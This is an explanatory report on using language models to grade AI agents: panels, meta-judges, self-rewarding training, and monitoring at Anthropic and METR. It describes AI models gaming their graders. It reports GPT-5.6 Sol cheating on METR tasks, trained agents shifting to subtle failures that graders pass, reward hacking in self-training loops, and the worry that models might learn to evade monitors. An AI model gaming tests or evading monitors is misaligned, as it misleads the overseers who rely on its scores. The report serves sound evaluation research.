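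A reference answer helps because the grader can compare the agent's work with it instead of solving the problem itself. Krumdick and colleagues found that Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, agreed with people more when given good human-written references than GPT-4o did when given model-written ones. A grader that writes its own reference may include the same errors it would make without one. If the agent's task is to issue a refund, the correct final state of the orders table can serve as the reference, though the grader may then reject good work that leaves the table in a different state.

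Checking an agent's work is sometimes easier than doing it, as when a grader can confirm a refund with a single query or run good tests on a program. It is no longer easier when the grader has to establish that something doesn't exist. If an agent claims to have bought the cheapest cereal, the grader can refute the claim by finding one cheaper box, but has to search the whole shop to confirm it. To confirm that a research summary omits nothing important, the grader would have to repeat much of the research, and if it runs on the same model as the agent, it might well miss the same papers.

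### What a panel can fix

The usual remedy is to use a panel of graders from different companies and average their scores or take a vote. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga et al., 2024) found that a panel of smaller models did better than a single large one, cost less than a seventh as much and showed less bias toward its members' own models.

How much a panel helps depends on how often its members make the same mistakes. Suppose n graders each have an error variance of σ², and the errors of any two have a correlation of c. The variance of their average is

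σ² × [1 + (n − 1)c] / n

Averaging k unrelated graders would give σ²/k. Setting the two equal shows how many unrelated graders the panel is worth:

k = n / [1 + (n − 1)c]

| Graders on the panel | c = 0 | c = 0.2 | c = 0.5 | c = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 5 | 2 | 1.25 |

If the correlation between graders' errors, c, is 0.5, three graders are as useful as one and a half independent ones, and no panel is more useful than two. The developer can estimate c from labelled conversations. Suppose two graders each get 14 of 100 conversations wrong. If their errors were unrelated, they would both be wrong on about 2 of them. If they are both wrong on 8, the correlation is (0.08 − 0.14²) / (0.14 × 0.86), or 0.50. The rate at which their verdicts agree can't replace this calculation, because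 two excellent graders agree mostly by being right.

Voting has a similar limit. If three graders each miss 30% of bad refunds and their errors are unrelated, the majority vote misses 22%. If all three act as one grader on half of the cases, the correlation between their errors is 0.5 and the majority misses 26%. The developer then pays for three graders but catches only 4 more of every 100 bad refunds than with one.

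The formula covers only errors that vary from case to case. If three graders overstate an agent's success rate by 8, 10 and 12 points, their average is 10 points too high, and adding more graders with the same tendency won't lower it. The correlation doesn't reveal this bias, because it measures how errors vary around their average. Averaging reduces a bias that only one grader has. If one grader overrates its own model by 9 points and the other two don't, the average is 3 points too high, and leaving that grader out removes this bias.

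Ameur and colleagues show that three graders can replace human labels altogether if all three do better than chance and their errors are unrelated once the true result and the type of trajectory are known. A developer can then work out the agent's success rate and each grader's error rates from the pattern of agreement among the three. Two graders generally aren't enough. The method works because graders with unrelated errors agree mainly when they are right. If the graders share errors, the method overestimates their accuracy.

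In a simulation by Ameur and colleagues, the method's average error rose from 0.9 to 3.4 percentage points as the graders' errors became more dependent. An estimate based on human labels for a random 10% of trajectories stayed within 1 point. In another example, the method estimated a success rate of 50.2% when the true rate was 52.5%. Allowing for dependence between the graders turned this estimate into a range from 41.3% to 59.7%, which is too wide to rank most agents. The developer can't tell from the graders' verdicts alone how dependent their errors are, and so still needs outside evidence such as human labels. Ameur and colleagues recommend a random human audit as the default and a panel as an additional check.

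Using graders that check different evidence may reduce shared errors more than using different models. A database query and a grader that reads the chat are unlikely to be wrong about the same refunds. Adding another model to review the panel's verdicts doesn't guarantee that its errors will be independent of the panel's. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) lists shared model biases among the unsolved problems of such reviews.

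### Anthropic's index of AI-led research

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, includes a prototype index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. The index depends on Anthropic's models rating work by Anthropic's models, using Slack messages and other internal records. The scale comes from the nonprofit Epoch AI and, as Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains, runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. At AL3, AI can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, or "leads", it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

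They rated 26% of August's work at AL4, up from less than 1% in February. They rated more than 90% at AL3 or above and none at AL5. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* dates the starting figure of 1% to March.

Self-preference could inflate the 26% if the rater credits Claude with decisions that people made. Gaps in the records could also inflate it. If Claude writes that it found and fixed a bug but leaves out the engineer who told it where to look, a rater that sees only that account may give Claude too much credit, just as a refund grader may accept "Done, your refund is on its way" as true. The figure could also be too low, because people may discuss a project on Slack without mentioning how much of it Claude did.

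If the rater was equally lenient in February and August, its leniency probably can't explain most of the rise. If only 10% of the work in August was really at AL4 and another 80% was at AL3, the rater would have to rate a fifth of the AL3 work as AL4 to reach 26%. At the same error rate, an index below 1% in February would mean that less than 5% of the work was at AL3 then, which seems low for a company that makes coding agents. The increase is therefore more credible than the exact level, unless the rater's errors changed between the two months, which could have happened if, for example, Claude wrote more of the records by August.

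Epoch AI's scale defines the ratings independently of the company, but a model may still apply the definition incorrectly. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of standard methods. Anthropic also plans to have evaluators from several outside organizations monitor metrics such as this one, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. They could test the index by rating a random sample of tasks themselves and asking the people involved who made the main decisions. The results would show how often AL4 ratings are too high and AL3 ratings too low.

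METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) addresses the related question of how much AI speeds up the company's research. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR interviewed employees and analyzed internal data provided over about 11 weeks. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the increase to AI. This is consistent with a rising index but doesn't confirm the 26%, because Claude could save a lot of time through many small jobs at AL3, or little time at AL4 if people had to check everything it did. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers can't fully check METR's reasoning.

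A shared blind spot could do more harm in the automated monitoring that Anthropic describes alongside the index. According to Mint, an online monitor screens every agent action before it takes effect, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, which passes about 50 of the most serious to people. As in Pisupati and colleagues' study, people who read only flagged cases can't tell what the monitors miss, so they would also need to read a random sample of the rest.

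## When models check graders or learn from their verdicts

A shop that can't pay for enough human labels might use another model, called a meta-judge, to check its refund grader's verdicts on the agent's work. Developers also train agents on model verdicts, so the grader's mistakes affect how later agents behave.

### How a meta-judge works

Suppose the refund grader passes a conversation because the customer wrote "I'd like my money back." The meta-judge receives the conversation, the rubric, the verdict and this reason. The conversation shows that the customer wrote the message before anyone had named an amount. The shop's rubric doesn't count that as a confirmation, so the meta-judge can overturn the pass. Now suppose the grader passes another conversation because the agent wrote "Done, your refund is on its way." If neither model can query the orders table, the meta-judge will probably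 accept this reason, because nothing in the chat contradicts it.

In their January 2026 survey, Silva and colleagues conclude that meta-judging mostly tests whether a verdict is internally consistent, rather than whether it is true. Most of their evidence comes from four papers, which use the meta-judge's opinion in different ways:

- Li, Mohamud and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs as Meta-Judges*, score each verdict and discard those with low scores.
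- Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Many Minds*, give the meta-judge verdicts from several graders. It either selects one or writes a new verdict of its own.
- In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), the meta-judge picks the better of two verdicts on the same response. The choice becomes training data for the grader.
- A paper on "Self-Rationalization" trains a grader on comparisons between its own explanations. Silva and colleagues report that the new explanations won 62% of comparisons.

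### Measured gains and failures

Li and colleagues tested their filter on JudgeBench, where each question comes with one right and one wrong answer, so the test doesn't rely on human preferences. GPT-4o-mini picked an answer from each of 350 pairs. Meta-judges then scored its verdicts from 1 to 5 on seven criteria, such as accuracy and logical soundness, and kept only those with a weighted score above 4.5.

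| Verdicts kept | Share correct |
|---|---|
| All of them | 61.7% |
| Those that GPT-4o-mini itself rated highly, using a short rubric | 68.9% |
| Those that two models rated highly after a discussion | 72.6% |
| Those with a high average score from two models | 75.6% |
| Those that two models separately rated highly | 77.3% |

Li and colleagues call the last method majority voting, but with two meta-judges a majority means both. They don't report how many verdicts passed this filter, but on the 154 knowledge questions, their precision of 79.07% is possible only if the filter kept 43 or 86 verdicts, which means it discarded at least 44%. A shop would need another way to grade the discarded conversations, which are probably the harder ones. Li and colleagues also chose the two models by their results on the same 350 verdicts, so 77.3% is probably somewhat too high.

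The filter depends on a capable meta-judge. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B chose the right answer 50.3% of the time, about chance. Accuracy rose to only 51.8% when Llama filtered its own verdicts, but to 67.8% when GPT-4o was the meta-judge. The form of the question matters too. Meta-judges that answered only "correct" or "wrong" hardly improved on GPT-4o-mini's raw verdicts.

Ma and colleagues measured how often a grader kept its choice between two answers when they swapped the order, lengthened one answer, added a claim that most people preferred one, or asked the grader to reason first. On one data set, GPT-4o-mini kept its choice after a swap 79.3% of the time when it worked alone and 85.4% of the time when it wrote a verdict after reading those of four graders. But across all four changes, meta-judges, which work from other graders' verdicts, were slightly less consistent than single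 graders. The claim about what most people preferred swayed DeepSeek-V3 more easily when it selected from four verdicts than when it worked alone, and its consistency fell from 68.8% to 63.8%.

Debates between two models did worse. After one round, DeepSeek-V3's consistency when the answers were swapped fell from 82.1% to 71.5%, though part of the drop may have come from instructions that encouraged the critic to disagree. Ma and colleagues also added a grader designed so that it can't favor an answer because of its position. This helped in debates, but meta-judges that selected a verdict didn't favor that grader's, apparently because they couldn't tell which source was more reliable.

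### Who checks the checker?

A meta-judge can be wrong, so the developer needs some reason to trust it. Another model could check it, but that model would need checking too, and so on without end. In *Who watches the AI watchers?*, Brodsky quotes Kush Varshney of IBM, who calls this problem "validating validators" and considers it an open research question.

Adding meta-judges can still remove errors. Suppose the refund grader passes 50 bad refunds. No available model would notice 20 of these errors, and each meta-judge catches half of the others that reach it. One meta-judge leaves 35 errors, two leave about 28 and three leave about 24. The number never falls below 20, and the developer can't learn from the models' verdicts that those 20 exist.

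*Survival is the Only Reward* (2026) applies a similar argument to training. A model that learns from its own output needs a signal that separates good examples from bad ones. According to the paper, neither the model's own preferences nor those of a checker model are enough, because the two tend to settle into high scores without real success, a problem known as reward hacking.

The regress ends if the last check is something other than a model's opinion. For the refund agent, that could be a database query, a fault that the developer planted, a later real-world event or a human audit, each of which provides evidence of something different.

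Querying the orders table shows whether a return was recorded, regardless of how confident or polite the agent sounded, but not whether the customer agreed to the return.

To plant a fault, the developer might take a good conversation and delete the customer's confirmation. They know the correct verdict because they created the error, so they can measure how often the grader and the meta-judge catch it. They can also make as many such cases as they need, without searching random conversations for natural failures. METR (2025) used a related method for MALT, a collection of 10,919 trajectories from 21 models. It instructed the models to misbehave in some of the trajectories, and this misbehavior may be more obvious than the natural kind. Results on planted faults apply only to faults of that kind, and they don't show how often an agent makes the error in normal use.

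A later outcome, such as a customer's complaint that the money never arrived, is evidence about the result itself, but it may take weeks and it's incomplete. A customer who received a refund they weren't entitled to has no reason to complain, so a shop that relied on complaints would miss most of those errors.

A random human audit can cover any criterion that people understand, including whether the customer agreed, though people also make mistakes.

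### Learning from its own verdicts

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, had one model write responses, grade them and learn from the grades. They started with Llama 2 70B and trained it on 3,200 human-written examples of good responses and 1,630 examples of grading. They had kept only grading examples whose scores matched human rankings. Each further round went as follows:

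1. A separate, fixed model writes new prompts.
2. The model in training writes four responses to each prompt.
3. The same model scores every response out of 5 three times, and the scores are averaged.
4. The responses with the highest and lowest averages form a pair. Pairs with equal scores drop out.
5. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a training method that works on such pairs, makes the better response more likely relative to the worse one. The result is the model for the next round.

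| | After human examples | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Agreement with human rankings of two responses | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Mathematics, code and reasoning, out of 10 | 3.83 | 4.05 | 4.17 |
| Other subjects, out of 10 | 8.55 | 8.79 | 9.10 |

The model improved both at answering and at grading, but most of its gain as a grader came from human data. The grading examples had raised its agreement with human rankings from 65.1% to 78.7%, and the two rounds of self-training raised it only to 81.7%. Its responses also became 2.3 times as long, which may have helped it win, since GPT-4 decided the winners and model graders tend to favor longer responses. A blind comparison on 50 prompts showed the same trend, but Yuan and colleagues did the judging themselves. They expected the gains to level off eventually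 but didn't run enough rounds to see when.

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* tries to delay this by training the grader as well. A single model, Llama 3 8B, writes seven responses to each prompt and grades each one 11 times. The researchers pick the response whose scores vary most, and the same model, acting as meta-judge, compares the verdicts on it two at a time, in both orders. They convert the wins into a chess-style rating for each verdict. They then use DPO to train the model to prefer the highest-rated verdict to the lowest-rated one, alongside the usual pairs of responses.

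The table gives win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, adjusted for length:

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding | 25.5% | 26.9% | 30.4% | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| With the meta-judge | 25.5% | 27.9% | 32.7% | 35.5% | 39.4% |

The original model scored 22.9% before any of this training. Self-rewarding alone had nearly stopped improving by the fourth round, while the version with a meta-judge gained another 4 points. On Arena-Hard, which has more difficult prompts, the final scores were 27.3% for self-rewarding alone and 29.1% with the meta-judge, a difference that could be due to chance.

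The meta-judge quickly became biased toward higher scores. It preferred the verdict with the higher score 63% of the time at first and 98% of the time after one round of training. The grader learned from these choices, and its average score for the same kind of response rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5. A grader that gives nearly everything full marks can't identify the better response. The researchers trained the grader only in the first two rounds, and its improved agreement with human rankings didn't last through the later ones.

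### Do such loops keep improving?

*Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) notes that earlier self-rewarding methods do poorly in mathematics, and has the model grade each step of a solution instead of the whole. The later *Co-rewarding* (2025) examined three methods that reward a model for being confident or for giving the same answer repeatedly, both of which a model can do while being wrong. When training collapsed, all three did substantially worse on four mathematics tests.

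When the same model writes and grades responses, training can increase its reward by improving the responses or by making the grader more lenient, and the reward alone doesn't show which happened. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) reports that a model trained this way without safeguards drifted toward approving almost every response. Its score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, fell by about 19 points in 400 training steps and ended well below where it had started.

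Using code as the grader removes this leniency, but training can still fail. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026), a small Qwen model learned competitive programming from a check that passed or failed each program. The share of problems it solved at the first attempt rose from 25% to 81% in 50 steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) concludes that self-training can make a model worse even when the reward is correct. A developer would notice this collapse because the model was failing the same check it was learning from. When a model grader becomes too lenient, the scores it gives rise, which can hide the problem.

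*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) supports optimism with mathematical guarantees for repeated self-rewarding, but its reward is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to its own response, not a written verdict based on a rubric. The guarantees don't carry over to a refund grader, which may assign a high probability to a wrong reading of "ok, whatever".

These results don't show that every loop must collapse. The studies used different models, rewards and training methods, and the two from 2024 stopped while win rates were still rising. But a developer can't assume that a loop that improved for three rounds will keep improving over many more.

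### Why a validated grader can fail later

A separate grader that never changes can fail too, because the agent changes. Suppose half of an agent's refunds are good. Its bad refunds fall evenly into obvious failures, which the grader catches 90% of the time, and subtle ones, which it catches 10% of the time. The grader's specificity is therefore 50%. The shop now trains the agent on the grader's verdicts. A bad refund that passes earns the same reward as a good one, so the agent gives up the obvious failures and may replace them with subtle ones:

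| In 100 refunds | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 50 | 50 |
| Obvious failures | 25 | 0 |
| Subtle failures | 25 | 50 |
| Specificity | 50% | 10% |
| Pass rate, at 95% sensitivity | 72.5% | 92.5% |

The pass rate rises by 20 points, but the agent handles no more refunds correctly than before. The grader treats each type of failure as it did in the validation study, but the mix of failures has changed. Correcting the new pass rate with the old error rates increases the error, because the Rogan–Gladen formula gives (0.925 + 0.50 − 1) / 0.45, or 94%. This can happen without the agent intending to deceive. Before training, about a third of the conversations that passed were bad refunds, and training reinforced what passed.

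Choosing between agents by their pass rates has a similar effect, even if nobody trains them, because it favors agents whose failures are subtle.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) measured this kind of gap. A language model graded solutions to reasoning problems by answering questions about them, such as whether they were correct, and its answers determined the reward for the model being trained. Accuracy improved strongly at first. When the researchers continued training far beyond the point where accuracy stopped rising, it eventually dropped sharply while the reward kept increasing, because the trained model had learned to produce wrong solutions that the grader accepted. Stopping early avoids the drop but leaves the grader just as easy to fool.

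Giving the grader the true answers to 10% of the problems prevented the collapse, and so did giving it only 1%. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trains models to predict how an agent's environment will respond, similarly bases part of the reward on a rule-based check that a model grader's biases can't influence.

Rewards can fail to track performance in other kinds of training as well. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run in which the reward stayed at about 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers on held-out questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. The researchers suspected that the model was running out of space for its answers, so they doubled the length limit, but the problem returned. They then blamed the design of the reward.

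An audit of 100 random conversations from after the training would be enough to reveal the change in the refund agent. People would find about 50 bad refunds, of which the grader would have caught about 5. The 95% interval for the grader's specificity would run from 4% to 21%, far below the 50% from the validation study. The shop should keep the audit out of the training data, as with any held-out set.

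### The time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol

Rule-breaking can also make a result depend on how evaluators score the rule-breaking. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the best grader in *OSWorld-Pro*. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The evaluation used more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

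METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits bugs in the evaluation environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. It detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same agent software.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
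| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

That interval is so wide because leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the longest tasks. Counting the cheating attempts as failures gives the most cautious estimate, but any that METR missed may still count as successes. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers robust. It used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that the model's software and research abilities were not far beyond those of its rivals.

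METR's post doesn't explain how models and people divided the work of finding the cheating, but its earlier projects suggest some possibilities. For the uninstructed runs in MALT, METR found misbehavior through unusual scores, keyword searches and manual review, and people reviewed 2,690 runs in all. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) compared a model monitor with a check for suspiciously high scores, on trajectories from an older Claude model. Two cases of reward hacking were found by both methods, two by the monitor alone and one by the score check alone. METR therefore warned that it might be significantly underestimating the total. NIST, the American standards agency, recommends that evaluators use AI tools to help people review more transcripts.

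METR found it reassuring that OpenAI's monitoring had caught overt misbehavior. It was also reassured that OpenAI avoids training models against their written reasoning, because such training could teach them to hide their intentions. If future models appeared to misbehave much less, METR might worry more, because the models could have learned to evade the monitors. The refund shop would face the same doubt if its grader suddenly reported fewer violations after training.

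### Can models do all the checking?

People can't read every trajectory, and on some tasks they can't tell which answer is right. Li and colleagues argue that agreement with people is a poor target for a grader in those cases. Their filter needed only a basic rubric from people. Yuan and colleagues' model became a slightly better grader by learning from its own verdicts. In Brodsky's article, Dev Nag, who runs the software company QueryPal, argues that such systems extend human judgment because they start from standards people set. He cites Meta's Self-Taught Evaluator, which learns from AI-generated examples and agrees with human judgments 88.7% of the time on RewardBench. An imperfect chain of models may well be better than the alternative for a shop that would otherwise check nothing, or that has to block a bad refund within seconds.

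However, all of these successes depend on evidence from outside the chain. JudgeBench has known answers, and Yuan and colleagues compared their model's grades with human rankings. Without such references, nobody could tell whether a filter was keeping the right verdicts or the wrong ones. The models' own scores are least informative when a loop goes wrong, because they can keep rising while accuracy falls. Varshney compares the risk to holding a microphone close to a loudspeaker, where the system amplifies its own noise.

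Outside evidence may also be affordable. If the shop trained its agent on 20,000 conversations, having people label 1% of them would cost $6,000 (200 labels at $30 each). In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, correct verdicts for 1% prevented a collapse, but those problems had definite answers, so refund conversations might need more. The shop could audit the agent during training and add labels if the grader starts to miss more failures.
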